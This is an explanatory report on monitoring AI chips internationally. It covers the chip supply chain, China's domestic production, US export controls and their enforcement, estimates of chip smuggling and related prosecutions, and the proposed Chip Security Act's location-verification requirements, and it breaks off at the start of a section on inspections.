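# Monitoring AI Chips Internationally: Feasibility, Costs, and Comparisons with Guns and Prescription Drugs

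## AI chips, who makes them, and what monitoring them would mean

AI chips are processors for training and running large artificial intelligence models in data centers. Only a handful of companies can design or manufacture the best ones, and the most capable AI systems need tens of thousands at once. Governments and researchers have therefore proposed monitoring the chips by counting them as they leave the factory, recording who holds each one, checking where it is and, in the most ambitious schemes, verifying what it computes. The US government mainly wants to keep advanced chips away from China, while some researchers who regard powerful AI as a danger in itself want rival countries to be able to confirm that neither is secretly training a riskier system. Critics object to the expense, the loss of privacy and the power the records would give whoever keeps them.

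### What an AI chip is

The best-known AI chip is the H100, which the American company Nvidia began shipping in 2022. It is a graphics processing unit (GPU), a type of processor that engineers first developed to draw images on screens. GPUs also suit neural networks, because drawing images and running neural networks both consist largely of doing the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which informed much of the later debate, uses the term "AI chips" only for high-end data-center chips, not for the processors in phones and laptops.

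AI chips are much larger than phone processors and draw far more power. A phone processor may measure 137 square millimeters and draw perhaps 10 watts, according to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the computing industry. In an AI chip, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic (the logic die) can reach about 850 square millimeters, and the finished chip draws hundreds of watts. The finished chip is a package of several pieces. Nvidia's Blackwell generation joins two large logic dies to eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory dies piled on top of one another. The stacks sit beside the logic dies so that data arrive fast enough to keep the arithmetic units busy. One recent Nvidia package, the B300, costs roughly $40,000.

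Training a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, takes tens of thousands of chips that constantly exchange intermediate results over fast links. Sastry and colleagues calculate that 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. Running a single copy of a finished model takes far fewer chips, perhaps a few dozen. Chip monitoring is therefore better at detecting the training of new frontier models than the secret use of a stolen one.

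### From design to data center

Nvidia designs AI chips but has other companies manufacture them. According to Voronoi's *Ranked*, which covers five designers, Nvidia supplied about 65.5 percent of the computing power in AI chips shipped in the last quarter of 2025. Google supplied roughly 22 percent, and AMD, Amazon and China's Huawei each supplied much less. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that shipments of Google's own design, the tensor processing unit (TPU), had doubled in a quarter, to the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100s.

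Lithography machines use light to print circuits onto silicon wafers. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes machines that use it. EUV machines took several decades and billions of dollars to develop. A manufacturer without them can print each layer in several passes on older deep ultraviolet machines, but this is slower and more expensive, and it produces more defective chips.

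The factories, or fabs, also belong mostly to one firm, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). It took a record 72.5 percent of contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2026, against 5.9 percent for Samsung and 5.4 percent for China's SMIC, according to figures from the market research firm TrendForce reported in The Tribune's *TSMC's global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Those shares cover all chips that one company makes for another, so they probably understate TSMC's share of AI chip production. Sastry and colleagues put its 2020 share of manufacturing with more advanced processes at about 90 percent.

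Two South Korean companies, SK hynix and Samsung, and one American company, Micron, make nearly all high-bandwidth memory. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix had 50 percent of the revenue, Samsung 33 percent and Micron 18 percent (EconoTimes, *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%*, 2026). The shares add up to 101 percent because of rounding.

The next step is packaging, in which a plant mounts the logic dies and memory stacks on a shared base called an interposer, whose dense copper wiring connects them. TSMC does this for Nvidia with a process it calls CoWoS. Packaging is the link in the supply chain where China is comparatively strong, since chip companies have sent assembly work to Chinese firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian for decades.

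Server assemblers put the packages into machines, typically eight to a server or 72 to a rack. Large assemblers include Foxconn and Quanta in Taiwan and Dell and Supermicro in the United States. More firms can do this work than any of the earlier steps. The chips also begin to change hands at this stage. Nvidia and its rivals book a sale when they deliver to the immediate customer, which may be an assembler rather than the company that will use the chips, as Epoch AI explains in the notes to its ownership data.

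At the end of the chain stand the cloud companies, which run the data centers and rent out much of the capacity. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. ("Hyperscalers" is the industry's word for the five, and "compute" its word for computing power. Meta is the odd one out, as it has no cloud business.)

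### How many chips there are, and whose they are

Chips differ so much in speed that the number of chips is a poor measure of total computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* therefore converts chip counts into H100-equivalents. It divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's 1,979 trillion, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

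Companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were in operation, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship 23 million in 2026, more than that entire total, and estimates that newly sold capacity doubles every nine months. So a registry that opened in 2027 and recorded only new chips would miss much of the existing capacity at first, but its coverage would improve fast.

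Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns the most AI computing power, about 5 million H100-equivalents or a quarter of the total. Chinese companies together own just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips and any capacity they rent abroad.

The companies that build the best-known models are mostly not among the owners. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million, and both rented nearly all of them, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Google DeepMind used perhaps 1.6 million, Meta's AI laboratory about 1 million, and SpaceXAI, which Elon Musk founded as xAI, about 0.6 million. Together, the five accounted for about 30 percent of all the AI computing power sold by then. The rest went to recommending videos and placing advertisements, to smaller developers,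 and to many other customers.

### China's own chips

China has a second, much weaker supply chain, which a monitoring scheme that worked through TSMC, ASML and the three memory makers would not cover. Huawei designs the leading Chinese AI chips, the Ascend series. SMIC manufactures them without EUV machines, on a process that fits about half as many transistors per square millimeter as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. An Ascend takes around eight months from the first step on the wafer to the finished chip, compared with about three months at TSMC on similar processes, according to a JP Morgan estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

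Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, while Nvidia's output will rise from 4.5 million to 5.9 million. The gap in computing power is far wider than the gap in chip numbers. Huawei's projected 2026 output has the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's total for that year, or 6 percent at the top of Epoch AI's range.

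Much of even this output has depended on foreign parts. Huawei stockpiled more than 2.9 million logic dies from TSMC despite export controls, according to an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis cited in The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. Chinese firms also bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM in late 2024, before US controls on it took effect. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. It estimates that only about 240,000 of that year's 1.5 million Ascend chips will contain Chinese-made HBM, and that half will use slower, ordinary memory.

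Memory is now the tightest constraint on Huawei's production of AI chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecasts that SMIC's capacity for advanced chips will grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. Huawei is also building its own fabs. The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026) reports that Huawei's memory supplier, CXMT, already has 9 percent of the world market for DRAM, the ordinary memory that is stacked to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). But CXMT has only begun to make HBM in quantity. Epoch AI thinks that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would still produce only about 1 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028.

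Monitoring depends on whether the unmonitored chips are enough to train a dangerous model, however many chips Nvidia makes. That percentage is therefore the wrong number to use here, though it may settle the commercial race. Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents exceed all that SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025. On assumptions that Epoch AI calls optimistic, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million in 2030, not far short of the whole world's stock in 2025. Other Chinese designers would add to that total. Cambricon was aiming for half a million chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*, though it competes with Huawei for SMIC's wafers.

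H100-equivalents overstate how useful Huawei's chips are in practice, because they measure theoretical performance and Huawei's software is years behind Nvidia's. The Chinese developer DeepSeek could not complete a training run on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Still, a monitoring agreement meant to last more than a few years would need China's participation, since control over Taiwanese, Dutch and Korean companies would not be enough.

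### What makes computing power governable

The usual argument for monitoring chips rather than data or algorithms comes from Sastry and colleagues, a group that included researchers at OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities. Anyone with a copy of an algorithm or a dataset can easily make more copies, whereas a chip is a physical object that only one party can use at a time. They argued that four properties make computing power useful for governing AI. It is detectable, since large-scale AI needs big data centers that use a lot of electricity. It is excludable, since people can be denied access to the hardware. It is also quantifiable, and its supply chain is highly concentrated. Some of these claims, made in February 2024, have held up better than others.

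Concentration has held up best. TSMC and Samsung together had 74.3 percent of contract chipmaking at the time of the paper and 78.4 percent by mid-2026. Ownership has also become more concentrated among the five hyperscalers. Only design has become less concentrated. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the data-center GPU market at over 90 percent, but that market excludes Google's and Amazon's in-house chips. Nvidia has 65.5 percent of a wider market that includes them. This makes monitoring only slightly harder, because most of these designers depend on the same few factories. The main exception is the Chinese supply chain.

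Large AI sites are detectable. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that by the start of 2026 the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City consumes. That total load is too large to hide. Sastry and colleagues conceded, however, that an owner might hide a single data center underground or inside another industrial plant, and that developers might learn to spread training over many small sites. Epoch AI's public catalog of large AI data centers still covers only a minority of the estimated stock of AI chips, so observers working from public information have not yet found most of them. The rest are not necessarily being hidden, because the catalog covers only large sites and is still growing.

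Anyone can look up how many operations an H100 performs per second, but the world's total computing power is much harder to quantify because companies do not consistently disclose how many chips they sell. In most of Epoch AI's estimates, the high end is about twice the low end. The chips would be easy to count if sellers were required to report their sales.

Excludability looks weakest. Sastry and colleagues reasoned that whoever possesses a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging the network cable. That is correct, but it also means that a smuggler who obtains a chip can decide who uses it. And stopping a company from buying chips does not stop it from renting them in another country.

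### Production, transfer, location and use

"Monitoring chips" can mean four different things. Monitoring production means counting chips at the fabs and packaging plants. Monitoring transfers means recording each sale, so that every chip has a known owner. Monitoring location means confirming that a chip is physically where its owner claims. Monitoring use means finding out what a chip computes, such as whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. Proposals often don't distinguish between these, but achieving one does not automatically achieve the next.

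TSMC knows exactly how many wafers it makes, but in 2024 it sold about $500 million worth of them to Huawei, a company it was not allowed to supply. This happened because the order came through Sophgo, which Epoch AI describes as a shell company. Even a perfect production count would not have prevented the sale, because the missing information was who Sophgo was buying for.

Knowing who bought a chip is also not enough to locate it. American cloud companies commonly build data centers abroad, and servers can cross a border while their paperwork stays in order. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the fullest public account of who has these chips, does not track where they are, and it lists the owners of a significant minority only as "Other". When smugglers took chips to China in violation of US export controls, the sales were recorded but the chips' actual locations were not.

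A monitor that knows who owns a set of chips and which building they are in may still not know how they are used. Outsiders have a fair idea of what chips Google owns, but Google divides them between its AI laboratory, its search and advertising business, and outside customers who rent them. As a result, Epoch AI can only estimate that the laboratory, Google DeepMind, was using between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents in December 2025. Finding out what the chips are computing is even harder, because a monitor cannot use satellite pictures and power bills to distinguish a training run from a chatbot serving many users. Sastry and colleagues also conclude that learning what runs in a data center requires its owner to monitor the machines and report, which makes the privacy problem acute.

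Checks on how chips are used also depend on accurate production counts and transfer records, because inspectors who verify every computation in declared data centers learn nothing about undeclared chips. Checking use is also harder than counting production. Counting production involves a few dozen plants at most and does not involve their customers, while checking use intrudes on the business of every company that rents a server and relies on techniques that are still largely in research.

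Governments have little experience monitoring AI chips, so it is hard to judge whether such records stay accurate, what they cost, and how people get around them. But governments have tried for decades to track guns and addictive prescription drugs from the factory to the final user. Like AI chips, these are physical goods with many lawful buyers and some dangerous ones.

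## US export controls and the chips that reached China anyway

The largest attempt so far to control where AI chips go began on October 7, 2022, when the US Commerce Department restricted sales of the most advanced ones to China. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs these export controls, which require sellers to get a government license to send certain goods to certain countries or buyers, or for certain uses. By the best available estimate, China got hundreds of thousands of restricted chips anyway. Chinese companies also rented chips in foreign data centers, which was mostly legal until November 2026.

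### How a license works

Whether a sale needs a license depends on the product, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. For AI chips, BIS's main test of the product is total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform per second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

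US export controls apply to chips made in Taiwan because BIS claims control over foreign products made with American technology. A controlled chip stays controlled after someone builds it into a foreign server, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Reselling it to another country, or sometimes to another company in the same country, can therefore require a new license. But the chip's holder is responsible for applying, and if the holder doesn't, BIS has no routine way to learn that the chip has moved.

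The exporter's application names the buyer, the final user and the intended use. BIS reviews it with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, according to the GAO, Congress's audit office. For the most sensitive sales, BIS starts from a presumption of denial that the applicant must overcome. It decides others case by case. In 2024 it processed more than 45,000 applications for goods of every kind, worth over $500 billion, according to a draft amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026).

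Many sales needed no license. Until November 2026, for example, a company could generally ship AI chips to a non-Chinese buyer in Malaysia or Singapore without one. Sellers instead had know-your-customer (KYC) duties. A seller may not ship if it knows that the goods will reach a prohibited user, and "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Sellers therefore have to look for red flags and resolve them before shipping. They also file an electronic record of the export and keep their records for five years. They had no general duty to check later whether the chips were still where they had been sent.

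### Who checks the buyers

The Commerce Department's inspector general describes two kinds of end-use check (Commerce OIG, 2026). In a pre-license check, officials look into a buyer before BIS decides on the license application. In a post-shipment verification, they go in person to check whether the goods are where they should be and are being used for the declared purpose.

BIS's export control officers made more than 1,400 end-use checks in 60 countries in fiscal year 2024. As of 2025, only 11 of these officers were abroad, according to the draft amendment, or 12 according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). With 11 officers, that comes to one check per officer every two working days, across all controlled products from machine tools to microchips. Post-shipment verifications cover less than 1 percent of the items exported to China and Hong Kong each year. That figure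 also covers all goods, so we can't tell from it how often anyone inspected AI chips.

Visits inside China need permission from the Chinese authorities, can take weeks or months to arrange, and are escorted, according to a congressional letter cited in an April 2026 report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which campaigns for tighter controls. Since October 2022, BIS has warned that it may tighten restrictions on companies whose governments prevent end-use checks, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China* explains.

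A few checks can still work if officials choose the right shipments, but Commerce OIG found in May 2026 that BIS had weak methods for identifying high-risk shipments and recorded the results poorly. The audit covered goods bound for Russia and Belarus, so it is only indirect evidence about chips.

In written testimony to Congress in July 2026, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, called the bureau's enforcement resources "spread too thin" (Kessler, 2026). He asked for money to expand the enforcement unit from 299 positions to 669 and its overseas staff from 25 to 65. (The 25 may include people whom the earlier count of 11 or 12 left out.) The bureau's budget for 2026 was $235 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations had already concluded that BIS's funding had barely grown since 2010 while its workload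 rose sharply, and that its fines were too small to make companies comply.

### The rules from 2022 to early 2026

The 2022 controls covered chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded by designing versions for China with slower links. In October 2023, BIS replaced the link speed criterion with performance density, a chip's computing power relative to its size. It also extended the license requirement to 43 countries, because chips could reach China through other countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). Nvidia designed another permitted chip, the H20, and China bought almost $18 billion worth before the Commerce Department required a license for it too in April 2025. The department lifted that restriction in July, and China then limited imports itself.

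In January 2025, the Biden administration published the far broader AI Diffusion Rule. Exporters would have needed a license to send advanced chips almost anywhere in the world, with easier terms for 18 favored countries and limits on how many chips others could receive. Companies were to comply from May 15, 2025, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*), so it never took practical effect.

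A less noticed rule from the same month, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), covered fabs and packaging plants. BIS issued it after TSMC unknowingly made chips for Huawei through Sophgo. It was meant to make manufacturers check more carefully who was ordering a chip and whether it was an AI chip. The House committee complained that Chinese designers without BIS approval could still place orders if their chips had fewer than 30 billion transistors.

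The Trump administration prepared its own worldwide rule in February 2026 and withdrew it on March 13. Under the draft, exports of 200,000 chips or more might have required security guarantees or foreign investment in American data centers (Freifeld, *US Withdraws Plan to Further Burden Close Allies Wanting AI Chips*, Reuters, 2026). According to press leaks summarized in Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), orders of fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have qualified for a simplified procedure, and larger orders would have needed advance approval. With these rules, BIS would have learned of nearly every large order of American AI chips worldwide. A former official told Freifeld that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration.

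### Licensed sales to China

By then BIS had reopened part of the Chinese market. Its rule of January 15, 2026 ended the presumption that it would deny export licenses for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200, which performs as many operations per second as an H100 but has more and faster memory, is within these limits. Newer Blackwell chips are too powerful to qualify.

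BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets out what the exporter must declare. For each chip model, the computing power sent to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received, and American orders must come first. The exporter must rule out military users, describe the Chinese customer's physical security, and explain how the customer will screen anyone who uses the chips over the internet. It must also give BIS a list of intended remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. A customer that rents out the chips may not pass on AI models trained on them to users not on the license, unless BIS agrees.

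Every shipment must also go through an independent American laboratory with no financial stake in the sale. The laboratory chooses a sample from the batch and measures its processing power, memory and links. This can catch an exporter that ships a better chip than it declared, but it doesn't show where the chip goes afterwards or who uses it. To track that, BIS relies on the declarations and whatever follow-up it chooses, and the rule sets no schedule for visits.

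The conditions have barely been tested. The House committee cited reports that China had approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s. But *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026), a brief from FDD, a Washington think tank that opposes the sales, says Kessler told Congress in July that there had been "very few shipments". Bloomberg's Eastland reported that Nvidia announced in November that it had stopped selling licensed H200s.

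### Renting chips abroad

Some of China's largest technology companies turned to renting chips abroad. According to press reports collected by the House committee, Alibaba trained its Qwen models in Southeast Asian data centers, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, arranged to use about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia through the company Aolani Cloud.

Chinese companies could rent computing power without smuggling chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recounts that BIS had long advised that computing services fell outside its rules because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. BIS now maintains that a license was already necessary if a Chinese company used more than half of a data center's computing power. In its May 2025 guidance, BIS also told suppliers to treat the training of models for Chinese companies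 as a red flag for military or weapons uses. Despite these limits, the rental business grew openly.

BIS closed most of this gap with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. A supplier now needs a license if it knows that a data center anywhere abroad will provide companies from China or other arms-embargoed countries with more than 12 million TPP. That is the combined performance of about 750 H100s, far fewer than frontier training takes. The ByteDance arrangement would far exceed this limit, since it reportedly involves nearly fifty times as many chips, and they are B200s, which are more than twice as fast as H100s.

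This goes further than earlier controls because the duty continues after the sale. If a data center with American chips later rents them to Chinese customers above the threshold, its operator needs a license, even if another company imported the hardware. Operators already serving such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one. Suppliers must ask who a data center's customers are and who owns them. If the data center won't answer, BIS presumes the supplier knew of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Systems that only recommend products or videos are exempt if the supplier reports the arrangement.

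The same rule formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule and introduced license requirements for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a heightened risk of diversion. American-owned recipients are exempt as long as the supplier files monthly reports listing the parties, their ultimate owners, the destination, the product, the quantity and the date. These reports are the closest thing to a chip registry in the US rules so far, but as National Law Review describes them, they list quantities of a product rather than the serial numbers of individual chips. Malaysia's trade minister announced in November that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

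The November rule may not survive in its present form. WilmerHale's lawyers doubt whether BIS has the authority for everything in it, because BIS earlier supported a bill that would give it power over remote access, apparently thinking it lacked that power, and Congress has not passed the bill. The rule also faces a practical difficulty, since only the data center's operator can readily see how much computing power each customer uses.

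### How many chips were smuggled

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that about 660,000 H100-equivalents of computing power had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be roughly a third of China's AI computing power, and the top of the range would be most of it.

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch AI estimated the number in two ways. To estimate how many chips left legitimate channels, it added up the cases that prosecutors and journalists had reported in 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted these for allegations that might be false and chips that might never have arrived, then scaled the result up to allow for undetected cases, which gave about 530,000. To estimate how many chips arrived in China, it multiplied the number of gray-market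 sellers by the number of chips each might sell. Reporters had found 70 to 100 sellers in 2024, and the model assumed each sold somewhere between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. After adding an allowance for buyers who don't use such sellers, Epoch AI got about 700,000. The published estimate combines the two figures, giving more weight to the one based on reported cases.

Epoch AI's estimate depends heavily on how much smuggling is discovered. It assumed between 10 and 80 percent, with a middle value of 25 percent based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Server smuggling may be easier or harder to detect than tax evasion, and there is no way to tell yet. Two cases, involving Supermicro servers and the Singaporean company Megaspeed, account for nearly nine-tenths of the reported total, and no court has ruled on either. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that no Megaspeed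 chips reached China.

Earlier estimates are similar. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch AI's estimate for that year is 169,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Their agreement is weaker evidence because the estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the think tank's figure, and Epoch AI used the think tank's assumptions about sellers.

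All these figures cover only chips physically moved into China. Epoch AI excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, so its estimate understates the American computing power available to them.

Public records confirm only a tiny part of the trade. C4ADS (2026), a research organization that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese procurement notices and Southeast Asian trade data. It found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went to China or Hong Kong through other Asian countries between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. These numbers cannot support an estimate in the hundreds of thousands of chips, but documents that name the product are better evidence than a broker's account to a journalist. C4ADS thinks its findings almost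 certainly understate the trade, since it counted only chips that the documents name.

FDD (2026) cites a New York Times report that the Chinese military tried to buy advanced Nvidia chips before and after the controls began. In February 2026, a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek was using Blackwell chips, which are banned from sale to China. No inspection has publicly confirmed this claim.

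### The prosecutions

The House committee's report lists the main criminal cases as they stood in April 2026. Most were still allegations.

| Case | What prosecutors or police alleged | Status in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore, February 2025 | Diversion of Dell and Supermicro servers through a false end user | Nine arrests, three people charged |
| ALX Solutions, California, August 2025 | At least 21 shipments of chips worth tens of millions of dollars | Two people charged |
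| Janford Realtor, Florida, November 2025 | Exports of Nvidia chips, paid for with $3.89 million from China | Four people charged |
| Operation Gatekeeper, December 2025 | Exports or attempted exports of at least $160 million in H100s and H200s | One guilty plea, two people charged |
| Supermicro, March 2026 | Diversion of servers worth $2.5 billion | Three people indicted |
| Thai front companies, March 2026 | Attempted purchase of 750 servers worth $170 million | Three people charged |

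The methods were much the same across these cases. A company with a plausible name bought the chips, claimed they were for itself or for a customer in a third country, and sent them on to China. In one case, the supposed buyer was a Florida real estate firm.

Guilty pleas are stronger evidence than indictments. Epoch AI's list includes 1,776 H100s from a company called Hao Global that, according to a plea deal, are believed to have reached China. The Supermicro case rests on an indictment of one of the company's co-founders and two associates. Prosecutors say that most of the servers went to China, but the only amount they specify is $510 million worth, which they say arrived in April and May 2025. If the charges are true, all the goods in the scheme were together worth more than ten times BIS's annual budget.

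The Commerce Department has investigated Megaspeed, a company that rents out computing power, over possible smuggling, but the company has not been prosecuted. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI quotes. Nvidia had cataloged equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. C4ADS found that the company had a complicated ownership structure and concluded that its owners "may have ties" to China.

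Nvidia rejects the suspicion. It looked into earlier allegations of diversion and found no evidence, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Bloomberg in October 2026 that it had counted every chip deployed at Megaspeed, according to the news site Observer. A count of deployed chips doesn't show what happened to any that Megaspeed imported but never deployed. The gap of 50,000 doesn't prove smuggling either, because chips can sit in warehouses or move legitimately to other sites, and import records may contain mistakes.

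### Whether anyone had to follow the chips

The Megaspeed dispute shows that people can count chips after a sale. Nvidia did so, and there were import records to compare with its count, but no one had a duty to compare them regularly and explain the difference. The same is true of most chips sold since 2022. Sellers checked their customers before shipping, BIS visited very few of those customers afterwards, and no government kept a record of where each chip was. Tom's Hardware's *US Senate finds Commerce Department's efforts to enact bans and sanction inadequate* describes how BIS had to rely on chipmakers' voluntary compliance. Smuggling under these conditions is poor evidence that AI chips cannot be tracked, because hardly anyone was trying to track them.

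In the Supermicro indictment, prosecutors allege that the defendants got past audits with dummy servers and fabricated documents. A requirement to count chips would have achieved little there unless the auditors could also tell real chips from fake ones, for example by making each chip prove its identity electronically.

Even a reliable count would mainly help American officials stop the next shipment, because they can't retrieve a chip once it is in China, and reselling it there is not a crime. That benefit could be considerable, since the largest alleged schemes went on for months and grew over time. Similarly, Epoch AI says that investigators who catch a repeat smuggler can usually reconstruct the earlier deliveries, though by then the chips are gone.

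Tracking chips would not have prevented every problem, either. It would have come too late to stop TSMC from making dies for Huawei, and the B200s that ByteDance reportedly rented were in Malaysia, where their owner said they were. Preventing such cases requires better information about who is ordering or using a chip, which the foundry rule of 2025 and the remote-access rule of 2026 are meant to provide.

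In early December 2026, Congress was close to requiring location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad, to address smuggling. Eastland reported on December 4 that congressional leaders had agreed to include the Chip Security Act, which would create this requirement, in the annual defense bill. Nvidia had just announced tracking software for some of its foreign customers.

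## The Chip Security Act and checking where a chip is

The Chip Security Act would require the US Commerce Department to ensure that someone can verify whether an AI chip sent abroad has ended up in China. The bill lets the department choose the method. Most of the debate has been about pings, in which a server at a known location sends the chip a signal and the time the chip takes to reply sets an upper limit on its distance from the server. The physics is simple, and engineers have shown the method working on an Nvidia chip, but the published tests are small.

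### What the bill requires

Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Sponsors of the House version included Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat. The original Senate text gave the Commerce Secretary 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip. Later drafts allow more time and more methods. The version described here is Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which he offered on June 28, 2026, as an addition to the House defense bill.

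In that version, any covered chip that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country must have a "chip security mechanism". The mechanism must make it possible to reliably verify whether the chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern". That is a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country the secretary names. The secretary must report to Congress on possible mechanisms within 210 days of enactment, propose regulations within 270 days and issue a final rule within a year. If the bill became law at the end of December 2026, the requirement would start by the end of 2027.

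The bill covers data-center AI chips already under export controls and the computers that contain them. It excludes ordinary central processors, chips that route network traffic, and anything that its maker did not design or market for data centers. Manufacturers such as TSMC don't have to provide the mechanism unless they also designed the chip. The bill does not direct the secretary to require physical changes to the hardware for location checks, so any method has to work with software on unmodified chips.

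None of the requirements apply to chips inside the United States, where several of the prosecuted smuggling cases began. A smuggler who buys chips from an American seller and ships them out under false papers will not voluntarily submit them to location checks at the border. The main requirement applies only when a chip is exported or changes hands, which leaves another gap for chips already abroad, although a separate clause lets the secretary verify the ownership and location of chips exported earlier.

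The bill states that nothing in it directs the secretary to require kill switches (remote commands that disable a chip), geofencing (software that stops a chip from working outside a permitted area), or anything else that may hinder how a chip works. It does not ban kill switches or geofencing. Two years after enactment, the secretary must study possible improvements, including ways to prevent unauthorized use, and may then require "enhanced" mechanisms. A secretary who wanted a kill switch could argue that the bill permits one.

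The secretary may also keep a record of each covered chip's location and current user, and may demand the necessary information from anyone who designs, makes, sells, ships or guards the chips. This optional record would amount to a chip registry for exports. The secretary could waive any requirement, but only after finding that the mechanisms unduly burden American competitiveness and are inconsistent with national security, and that other export-control powers have not solved the problem of competing foreign chips. The secretary would have to give Congress 30 days' notice of a waiver and a quantitative justification for it.

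### Where the bill stood in December 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. In July, Senate leaders were preparing to add it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, along with two other bills on chips and China, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article republished by Senator Banks's office. Of those two, the AI Overwatch Act would tighten limits on chip sales, and the Match Act would press allied countries to stop selling chipmaking machines to China.

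By November all three were in the Senate's defense bill, and the Trump administration had discussed them with lawmakers without endorsing them (The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026)). However, the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had called on the government to explore location verification.

On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval congressional leaders needed. Eastland's sources said that the negotiations had changed the three bills very little and that the combined text might appear within days. Both chambers still had to pass it. Congress has passed the defense bill every year for half a century, so the Chip Security Act had a good chance of becoming law, but details such as the deadlines could still differ from Huizenga's June version.

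### Inspections and declarations

The bill names three acceptable methods and lets the secretary approve others or combine them. Requirements may vary by region and by company, so a Malaysian start-up could face stricter checks than Microsoft.

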